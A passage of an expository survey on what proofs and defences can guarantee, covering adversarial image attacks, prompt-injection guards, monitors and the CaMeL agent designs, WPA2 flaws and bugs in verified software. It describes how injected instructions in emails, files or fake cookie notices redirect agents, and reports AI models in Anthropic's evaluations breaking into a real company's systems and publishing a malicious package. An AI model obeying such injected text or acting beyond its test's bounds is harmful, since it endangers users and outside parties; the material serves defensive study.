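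Other kinds of certificate work for larger networks. Designers can build a network so that its output scores never change by more than the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. If the leading score is 0.5 above the next one, no change smaller than 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 can alter the label, and checking this takes a single run of the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters, and certified accuracy kept improving with size. Engineers can't use the approach to certify an existing network and would have to replace it with one built under this restriction.

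Smoothing works with any classifier, but ordinary classifiers perform badly on noisy images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent. Later methods use a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to remove most of the noise before classification. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images still differ from real ones in ways that mislead the classifier. They raised certified accuracy further by training the classifier on the most misleading cleaned images.

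### Defences that failed once attackers knew about them

Many defences without proofs did well in their original tests and then failed under adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. Some of the defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, so the standard attacks failed and the networks looked robust.

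Later researchers knew that they should test adaptive attacks, but the ones they tested were often weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises one defence for being tested mainly against an attacker unaware of it, since such an attacker is not hard to defend against. The defence was also tested against an adaptive attack, which did hardly any better. The paper treats this as a warning sign, because an attacker who knows the defence should almost always do much better than one who does not.

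A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example, and a better search may find one later. A certificate covers every change to the input within its radius, including those that future attacks will find, so publishing the defence doesn't weaken the guarantee. If someone finds an adversarial example within the radius of a worst-case certificate, the proof or the software must contain a mistake. With randomized smoothing, the certificate could also be one of the rare false ones.

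### Patches, light and altered objects

An attacker in the street has no reason to keep the change small. Suppose a sticker on a sign covers 1 percent of a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. If it changes every value it covers from 0 to 1, the Euclidean size of the change is about 39, more than 30 times the radius of 1.16. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes its values by about 32 times a limit of 8/255 per value.

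Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey attacks of this kind:

- **Patches and patterns.** Printed patterns have hidden cars and pedestrians from detectors, including infrared ones. Patterns on the road surface have misled lane-keeping systems and made detectors report objects that weren't there.
- **Light.** Reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Other attacks use shadows, flickering light that people cannot see, or material that shows up only in a car's headlights.
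- **Objects and false signals.** Lidar systems have mistaken specially shaped objects for vehicles. Other attacks feed false signals to the lidar that agree with the camera image, so combining the two sensors doesn't expose them.

According to Gupta and Passerone, an attacker needs little more than a line of sight and something like a printed patch to attack a camera, but needs a calibrated laser to attack a lidar. Much of this evidence comes from tests of individual detectors, and some from simulators or scale models, so it doesn't show that a whole robotaxi would act on the false reading. Waymo's current cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and a patch that fools one camera may not fool the other sensors.

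### Certificates for larger changes

A certificate doesn't have to use a small radius. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites earlier certificates for patches and for transformations of the whole image. A patch certificate can be based on a vote among partial views of the image. Suppose an image has 100 columns of pixels, and a network classifies 100 overlapping bands, each five columns wide. A patch up to ten columns wide can touch at most 14 bands, wherever it is and whatever is printed on it. If all 14 switch from "stop" to "go", the lead of "stop" shrinks by 28 votes, so a lead of more than 28 certifies the label against every such patch. However, each vote relies on only a twentieth of the image, which may not be enough to recognise a traffic light.

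Certificates for geometric changes also exist, but some cover very little. One competition benchmark tests whether a classifier's label survives camera movement. Ladner and colleagues give one example of a movement it covers, a hundredth of a millimetre, which the delivery robot travels in five millionths of a second at top speed. Another benchmark covers slanted handwritten digits generated by a second network. A proof for this benchmark applies only to images the second network can produce, so someone still has to show that those images include the distortions a real camera would encounter.

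All these certificates require engineers to specify the set of possible changes in advance. The patch certificate assumes one patch of at most ten columns. Two such patches could switch 28 votes and cut the lead by 56, and a mirror that brightens the whole sign could affect every band. Separate certificates also don't automatically combine. A network with one certificate for a single patch and another for small changes to every pixel may still misread a sign when an attacker uses both at once.

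## What filters and action monitors can guarantee for language-model agents

A certificate for an image covers every change within a stated radius, but text has no natural radius. Adding the word "not" can reverse a message's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so limiting the number of altered words would not limit the effect. Suppose a company runs a language-model assistant that reads incoming email, searches the company's files, sends replies and pays invoices. Anyone who knows the assistant's address can send it any message.

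Prompt injection is an attack in which crafted text makes a language model follow instructions it was not meant to follow. In a direct injection, the user types the instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect injection as one in which the attacker puts them in an email, web page or document that the model processes during a task. For example, an invoice might include an instruction to forward the company's correspondence to the sender. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the weakness to models receiving the user's request and the attacker's email in a single stream. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and treat the rest only as information.

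Operators can intervene at two points. A guard inspects a text or program before it is used, and passes or blocks it. Examples include a filter on incoming email and a second language model that checks each reply. A monitor, as in runtime assurance, acts later and can stop the agent's next action, such as a payment.

Makers of guards usually report the share of known attacks that their guards catch. Willison considers 99 percent a failing grade in security, because an attacker looks for the remaining 1 percent. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. Published filters have often failed against attackers who adapted to them, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which such attackers had some success against every leading model.

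### When a perfect guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out when a guard can avoid mistakes altogether. They treat a policy as a set *B* of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and the model's output, and always finishes with a verdict. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can emit every finite string, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices, then

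$$\text{an exact guard for } B \text{ exists} \iff B \text{ is decidable}.$$

Decidable means that some algorithm can correctly determine, for every string, whether it belongs to *B*.

If such an algorithm exists, the guard can simply run it. For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string *w* is forbidden:

1. They run the model on every prompt with every sequence of random choices, in a fixed order, until it emits *w*. The search must end, because the model can emit every string.
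2. They give the guard *w* together with the prompt that produced it.
3. The guard is exact, so it blocks *w* if *w* is forbidden and passes it otherwise.

These steps are an algorithm that decides *B*. If *B* is undecidable, no exact guard can exist.

Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A guard that never passes a forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. This also applies to guards that are language models. A guard that makes random choices is still wrong at least half the time on some output.

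A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, but "never output a program that would delete the customer database" is not. If a program leaves the database alone, adding a final instruction to delete it creates a new program that deletes the database exactly when the original finishes running. A guard that always recognised programs that delete the database could therefore be used to determine which programs finish, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Amer and colleagues prove that a policy forbidding every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one is also undecidable.

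### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not give an average error rate. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that never passes a forbidden output and blocks a permitted one less than, say, 0.1 percent of the time. The guard has a finite list of outputs that make up more than 99.9 percent of use. It passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else. But for an undecidable policy, no general method can work out which outputs on such lists are permitted.

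A low average error on ordinary text also doesn't limit the damage from an attacker who chooses the outputs. If an attacker is behind a fraction α of uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. With an attacker behind one use in 1,000, a 10 percent success rate and a loss of £50,000 per success, the expected loss is at least £5 per use.

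Real models stop at a length limit, so they can't emit every string. With finitely many possible outputs, a table that lists the verdict for each one is an exact guard. For messages of 100 characters drawn from 26 letters and a space, the table would have about 10<sup>143</sup> entries, too many to write out, although a short program might give the same verdicts. Amer and colleagues prove that when the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. So the theorem doesn't rule out a perfect guard for the email assistant, but that doesn't help anyone build one.

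Engineers can also restrict what the model may produce. If every program it writes must finish within a known number of steps, they can run each program in isolation and check whether it does anything harmful.

The theorem also doesn't prove that filters against prompt injection must fail. Amer and colleagues show that no algorithm can recognise every message that leads a certain idealised reader to a harmful action, but that reader carries out every program encoded in a message exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that an agent that reads documents doesn't meet this description just because it is vulnerable to injected instructions. The main reason not to rely on such filters is their record of failures.

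### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

A guard that inspects a program has to predict what the program will do, whereas a monitor only has to recognise the next action. Suppose the operator lists the harmful actions, and the monitor can observe every action and stop any of them. If the monitor stops the listed actions and no others, it is exact, meaning that it prevents every listed action and never interrupts a program that has performed only permitted ones. This works even for programs that no guard could have classified in advance. More generally, Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden.

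Suppose the email assistant's monitor allows payments only to 40 approved suppliers, up to a total of £2,000 a day. No message can make the assistant pay anyone else, and an attacker who is one of the suppliers can take at most £2,000 a day. This worst-case guarantee requires no assumptions about the language model, just as guarantees in the Simplex architecture require none about the untrusted controller.

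The guarantee assumes that the monitor checks every payment. If the assistant can also log in to the bank through an unmonitored web browser, it could exceed the limits.

A check can also fail if the state changes before the system acts. Suppose the assistant has already paid £1,500 today, and two copies of it each request a payment of £400 at the same moment. Each check finds that the new total would be £1,900 and approves the payment, so the assistant pays £2,300 in all. In *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, Fernandez (2026) proves that no improvement to the rule can close this gap if other processes can change the state between the check and the action. The system has to check and pay in one indivisible step, for example in a database transaction. If a person approves a payment an hour after the request, the system must check the total again at that point.

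Some harm comes from the content of a message. If the assistant emails a customer the wrong dose of a medicine, the action is an ordinary email to a permitted address. To prevent this, the monitor would have to judge the text before the email is sent, which is the same problem the guard faces. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy on the text is undecidable, no monitor can do this exactly.

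### The claim that no finite set of guardrails is robust

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a stronger claim about guards, which the article calls guardrails. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the article, Vassilev said that, according to the proof, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev works at NIST, and the article had already appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

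The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a version due to Gregory Chaitin that concerns how long a program must be to produce a given string. Let *x* be a prompt that the policy blocks, and consider the statement

$$T:\ \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits}.$$

Only finitely many programs have up to *n* bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, *T* must be true for infinitely many of them. A program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of *T* for some prompt, then output that prompt. The program needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to store *n* and a fixed number of bits for everything else, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. If it found a proof, it would output a prompt that only programs longer than *n* bits can output, which is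 a contradiction. A reliable checker therefore can't confirm *T* for any prompt, even though *T* is true for infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output *x*, which a guard doesn't need to know to block *x*. Suppose a guard blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many such prompts satisfy *T*, and nobody can prove it for any of them once *n* is large enough. The guard still blocks them all, because it only has to find the word. The proof also selects *x* from the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so it never produces one that gets through.

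To support its conclusion, the proof would need a true statement, such as "*x* is forbidden", that the guard can't establish. Vassilev gives an example of such a statement earlier in the article but does not use it in the proof. Amer and colleagues' theorem does supply such cases when the policy is undecidable. Even then, a guard can stop every forbidden text by also blocking many permitted ones, so harmful text need not get through.

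Vassilev extends the claim to real models, which have a finite context window (a limit on how much text they can take in at once). With finitely many prompts, a table of verdicts is an exact guard for any policy that gives each prompt a verdict. Vassilev's claim and the result about bounded outputs can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because the table doesn't prove anything about program lengths and can block a prompt without confirming *T* for it.

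The proof for finite windows also has its own gap. If programs of up to *n* bits can output every forbidden prompt, *T* is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker doesn't confirm *T*, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm. With a finite window, this case always arises once *n* is large enough, because a program can contain the prompt it prints. The argument could therefore work only if *n* is larger than the length of the search program but smaller than the length of the longest program a forbidden prompt requires.

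Vassilev makes two more convincing practical observations: context windows are now so large that nobody could test every prompt that fits in one, and ordinary language is ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a historical or academic question, or a request for attack instructions. Someone would have to settle every such case before building a table of verdicts.

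NIST's announcement advises developers to keep searching for prompts that defeat their own guards, update the guards whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. NIST's advice is good even without the proof, since a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones, and a weakness in one company's system often exists in others. But updating a guard doesn't bound what the next successful prompt can do, which depends on what the agent is able to do once the prompt has misled it.

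### CaMeL plans before it reads

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes, states that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. It proposes restricting what agents can do. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

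In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind Bob of a meeting the next day. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. **Trusted planning.** A language model that sees the user's request, but not the email, writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. **Quarantined reading.** A second language model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything itself, and the planning model never sees its answer.
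3. **Tracked data.** The interpreter that runs the program tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email that anyone could have written, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
4. **Checked actions.** Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a security policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and Bob's address isn't among them, the interpreter refuses to send the reminder or asks the user for approval.

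Peters-Gill and colleagues call the guarantee from the first two steps control-flow integrity. Write *u* for the user's request, *d* for all the untrusted data and *P*(*u*) for the plan. Then

$$\text{actions}(u,d) \in \text{paths}(P(u)) \quad\text{for every } d.$$

Whatever the attacker writes, the agent only follows a path through a plan that was complete before it read any untrusted text. An injected instruction to forward the company's correspondence has no effect if the plan doesn't include forwarding.

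Willison had proposed separating the two models in 2023, but Debenedetti and colleagues found this was not enough. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own. The agent follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. The tags and policies in the last two steps are meant to stop this.

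### What the restrictions cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. The agent had to complete 16 tasks, three times each, both without attacks and with each of nine injections. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which tracks data in a similar way:

| Agent | Language model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
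|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. With only 16 different tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by about 19 to 27 percentage points either way. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, and the table omits them.

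Most of the attacks were unlikely to succeed even without the policies. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an injection, the attack needs an action that a sensible plan for the task would never include. For instance, an injection can't make the agent transfer money if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. A low overall attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that the policies work, because they matter mainly in the other 47 pairings.

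Planning before reading reduces the number of tasks agents complete, even with the policies off. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five language models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that each required several agents to work together. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agent committed to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can take only the steps its planner anticipated, while an ordinary agent can add a step when a search result shows that it needs one.

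The loss in performance is larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a program that covers every situation it expects on the screen. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models without this restriction.

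### Harms within the plan

Some users want the agent to follow instructions in a document. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same case in their tests and considered it outside CaMeL's threat model. The tags record where data came from, but they can't show whether a payment request is honest, so a policy that blocks every payment based on an untrusted file also blocks the genuine ones.

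A broad request can also undo the separation between planning and reading. In one benchmark task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of the attacked runs without policies, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out any tool command it found in the file, which let the attacker choose the agent's actions even though the agent followed its plan.

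An attacker can also influence which branch of a plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many of their plans include a step to close a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to the attacker's website. Policies for such agents are hard to write because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes giving each branch its own list of permitted websites and tools, drawn up from trusted information before the agent starts. An attacker might still trigger the wrong branch, but the agent could not go to a site outside that branch's list.

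If the user only wants a summary of an email, the attacker can make the summary false. The quarantined model reads the attacker's text and may repeat its claims. Tool policies can't prevent this, because the agent only displays text to the user who asked for it.

CaMeL's tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter updates a value's tag only when it runs an instruction that changes the value. If secret data causes the program to skip such an instruction, the unchanged value reveals something about the secret but keeps its public tag. They also found that CaMeL's retries can leak information, because whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on the secret. Each retry reveals little, but an attacker who can trigger many of them could recover the whole secret bit by bit.

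Randori avoids these gaps by running in a small programming language for which Garby and colleagues proved a theorem called noninterference. If two sets of inputs differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer gets the same distribution of outcomes from both, apart from whether the program finishes. A computer checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that runs the agent. The full theorem applies only to plans that never override a tag. Randori's planner can override tags by declaring in advance that it will trust certain data, and both successful attacks relied on this. Without such overrides, Randori completed 26 of the 48 runs with MiMo-v2.5 instead of 31. The guarantee also depends on developers labeling each data source correctly and putting checks on the right tools.

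CaMeL's users also have to write the policies and keep them up to date. When a policy requires approval for an action, Willison warns that people who get too many requests start to approve everything.

### Several agents, and plans checked in advance

Securing each agent separately doesn't secure a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents, with their policies turned off, to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A coordinator asked a database agent for the applications and put a summary of them in its request to a notification agent. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent treated the entry as data and kept to their plans, but the notification agent treated the coordinator's whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the data to that address.

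They proved that this problem is general. If a group of two or more such agents has a tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another, some user request will turn that data into another agent's instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The instruction part may not depend on any tool's output, and the data part stays hidden from the receiving agent's planner.

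On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded across five models without CaMeL. With CaMeL in each agent, the average fell to 0.2 percent, and with multi-CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger adaptive attacks might still work against it, so multi-CaMeL's result is stronger evidence of security because a proof supports it. That proof assumes correct tracking, and the current program inherits the gap in CaMeL's interpreter. The proof also covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, not agents that exchange messages freely.

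If an agent writes its plan in advance, the plan can also be checked before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before the agent uses any tool. If it finds a path that disconnects the computer without approval, it returns that path to the planner, which can revise the plan.

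This check is possible even though no algorithm can predict what every program will do, because CaMeL's plans use a restricted language and CaMeLoT simplifies them further. For example, CaMeLoT assumes a loop can repeat any number of times, so the check covers every real run of the loop and some that could never happen. The check may therefore reject a safe plan, as with an overestimated reachable set.

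## Why systems with proofs still fail in use

Multi-CaMeL can leak information even though its proof contains no mistake, because the current program doesn't track data as the proof assumes. Failures of this kind have four main causes. Any of them could affect the delivery robot after its engineers have proved that it stops by 9.8 m:

- The specification omits something. The robot stays out of the road but stops across a kerb ramp.
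- An assumption about the world is false. Wet leaves halve the braking that the proof relies on.
- The running code differs from what the engineers proved. Their proof covers a program that brakes at a reading of 7.5 m, but a technician has installed one that brakes at 8.5 m.
- The proof tool is wrong. Because of a bug, it accepts a stopping point of 10.8 m as short of the road.

### A handshake that stayed secure while its encryption failed

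WPA2 is a security standard that protects Wi-Fi connections all over the world. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the router already share a secret, such as one derived from the network password. They then exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake:

1. The router sends a random number.
2. The phone replies with a random number of its own. Each side can now calculate the same session key from the two numbers and the shared secret.
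3. The router sends a second key, for messages addressed to every device on the network.
4. The phone confirms that it has received message 3. It also installs the session key, which means that it starts encrypting with it.

In 2005, researchers published a proof that the session key stays secret and that each side is communicating with the right partner. Other researchers proved that the encryption itself is secure, provided that the phone never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. The phone combines each packet *m* with a string of bits *k*, which it calculates from the session key and the packet number. If it repeats a number, two packets get the same *k*, and anyone listening can cancel it out:

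$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the encrypted packets, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. A listener who can guess the first packet, which may be a routine message, can then read the second.

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) showed how to force such a repetition. The attacker sits between the phone and the router and blocks message 4. Because message 4 does not arrive, the router sends message 3 again. The phone then installs the same session key a second time, which resets the packet number to its starting value. The attacker can then decrypt packets and replay old ones under the most common encryption method, and can also forge new ones under two others.

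The attack does not contradict the 2005 proof, because the attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate either side in the handshake. As Vanhoef explains, the proof did not model when a device should install the key, so it did not limit how often a device could install it. The encryption proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake would ensure this.

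Following the standard more closely did not make devices safer. Windows and iOS escaped the main attack because they violated the standard by ignoring repeated copies of message 3, though they were still vulnerable to a related attack on the key for group messages. Some Linux and Android devices installed an all-zero key, apparently because the standard suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it.

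The first repairs were unproven, and in 2018 the researchers who had discovered the attack found ways around them. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. Earlier models typically treated encryption as perfect, whereas theirs let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. They proved that certain later repairs keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic.

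A year later, Vanhoef's *Fragment and Forge* reported three more design flaws in the Wi-Fi features that combine small packets or split large ones. One flaw involves a flag in each packet's header that indicates whether the encrypted contents are one packet or several. The flag is unprotected, so an attacker can flip it and make the receiver treat part of an ordinary packet as a separate packet of the attacker's choosing. Every device tested was vulnerable to at least one of the attacks, and some of the flaws dated from 1997. Vanhoef says they went unnoticed for so long partly because people did not regard these features as part of Wi-Fi's cryptography, so nobody had analysed them formally. The attacks forge packets without revealing the keys, so they do not contradict the 2020 proof either.

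### Systems that nobody knows how to specify

WPA2 at least has a written standard, which runs to more than 3,000 pages. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025), Dodds argues that most systems have no precise and coherent specification, and that for many of them nobody could write one. Galois verifies software for clients, and when its engineers ask a client whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour, the client has often never considered the question.

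Dodds distinguishes between work that is expensive and work that nobody knows how to do. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it because they have already verified another compiler. Nobody knows how to verify a web browser, because nobody can state exactly what one should do. The best-known successes of verification are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and operating-system kernels, which have clear boundaries and simple mathematical descriptions that their users agree on.

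PDF is hard to specify formally, even though it has a maintained standard and many working readers. Users blame the reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs faulty documents, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection, most documents were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, but the result neither matched what existing readers do nor defined what they should do. Dodds expects such specification problems to remain even if AI makes proofs easy to produce.

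Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying only one property. Dodds gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler checks that a program will not cause memory errors, whatever else it does. Similarly, "stay less than 10 m from the start" is a precise requirement for the delivery robot, even though nobody can write down everything that counts as considerate behaviour on a crowded pavement. The guarantee then covers only that property, so it does not cover the kerb ramp.

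### Measuring time instead of reading memory

Even when a property is well chosen, its proof depends on a model of the machine that runs the program. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps the programs on a computer apart. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that in a suitably configured seL4 system, no program can learn anything about another without permission. The proof covers everything that programs could pass through memory, including hidden storage inside the kernel, but not what a program can learn by measuring time.

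Timing can reveal secrets because programs share parts of the processor, such as the cache, a small and fast memory for recently used data. An attacker's program fills the cache with its own data, waits while another program runs, and then measures how long each item takes to read back. A slow read shows that the other program has used that part of the cache.

Suppose an encryption program splits a 128-bit key into 32 pieces of four bits, and uses each piece to select one of 16 table entries in different parts of the cache. If the attacker can observe each selection separately, 32 observations reveal the whole key, whereas guessing it could take 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. The theorem about memory remains true because the attacker's program has not read any of the encryption program's memory, but the key is no longer secret. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that engineers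 must deal with timing by other means.

### Tests that were not cut off from the internet

The AI company Anthropic tests how well its models can break into computers by having them search for a hidden piece of text on another machine in a fictional company's network. Nobody had proved these tests safe, but their safety rested on the same kind of assumption as many proofs, in this case that the test network was isolated. If it is isolated, nothing the model does, however unexpected, can harm outsiders.

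Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that this assumption had been false. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

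Anthropic discovered this in July 2026, when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs after a similar incident at OpenAI. The two affected organisations it could contact had not noticed anything. The first search missed some runs that had internet access. According to Anthropic's later assessment, these included a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. It believes that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

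Checking the assumption would have been far easier than searching for its consequences. Trying to open an outside website from each test machine before the tests began would probably have exposed the misconfiguration. Anthropic lists careful checks of every route to the internet among the measures that could have helped.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

To find out where verified software goes wrong, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes named IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and each came with proofs that a computer had checked. The researchers read the code and tested it with lost packets, duplicated packets and disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

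| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, and the libraries and memory it runs on | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that it had verified the files when the user had interrupted it |

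Nine of the eleven bugs in the first row could make servers crash or hang. One let a client slip in extra commands by putting a line break inside an ordinary request. Another crashed a function that the developers had verified, because their proof did not account for memory limits. The function ran out of memory while listing the more than 500,000 requests that one server had missed.

Some of these bugs could also count as false assumptions about the world. Chapar's method assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Unlike wet leaves, though, this problem was within the developers' control. They had chosen the protocol and could have made the assumption true by adding acknowledgements and retransmissions.

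The second specification bug was disputed. Clients often resend a request if they get no reply, so a server must recognise repeats to avoid, say, adding to a counter twice. IronFleet did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they were proving. An engineer who relied on the specification could still have expected a protection that it did not guarantee.

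The worst tool failure came from two bugs together. The prover in IronFleet's download could not start, because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries. A second program, meant to read the prover's report, stopped at the line giving the number of errors and missed the later line reporting that the prover had failed. It therefore accepted every program, including those with false assertions.

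The serious tool bugs were all outside the part that does the logical reasoning. Recent verifiers also contain mistakes, as the 2026 neural-network verification competition showed. A simple precaution is to occasionally give the tools a false claim and check that they reject it.

The study also gives good evidence that proofs work. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found none in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the servers consistent. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. But they plausibly explain the absence of protocol bugs by noting that a verified part can violate its proved properties only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification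 or the verification tool also misses it.

### A helicopter that attackers could not take over

The strongest evidence that proofs help against attacks comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its test vehicles were a small drone and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the helicopter's original software and, according to Klein and colleagues, could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how attackers entered the drone's software through its camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it back to their base.

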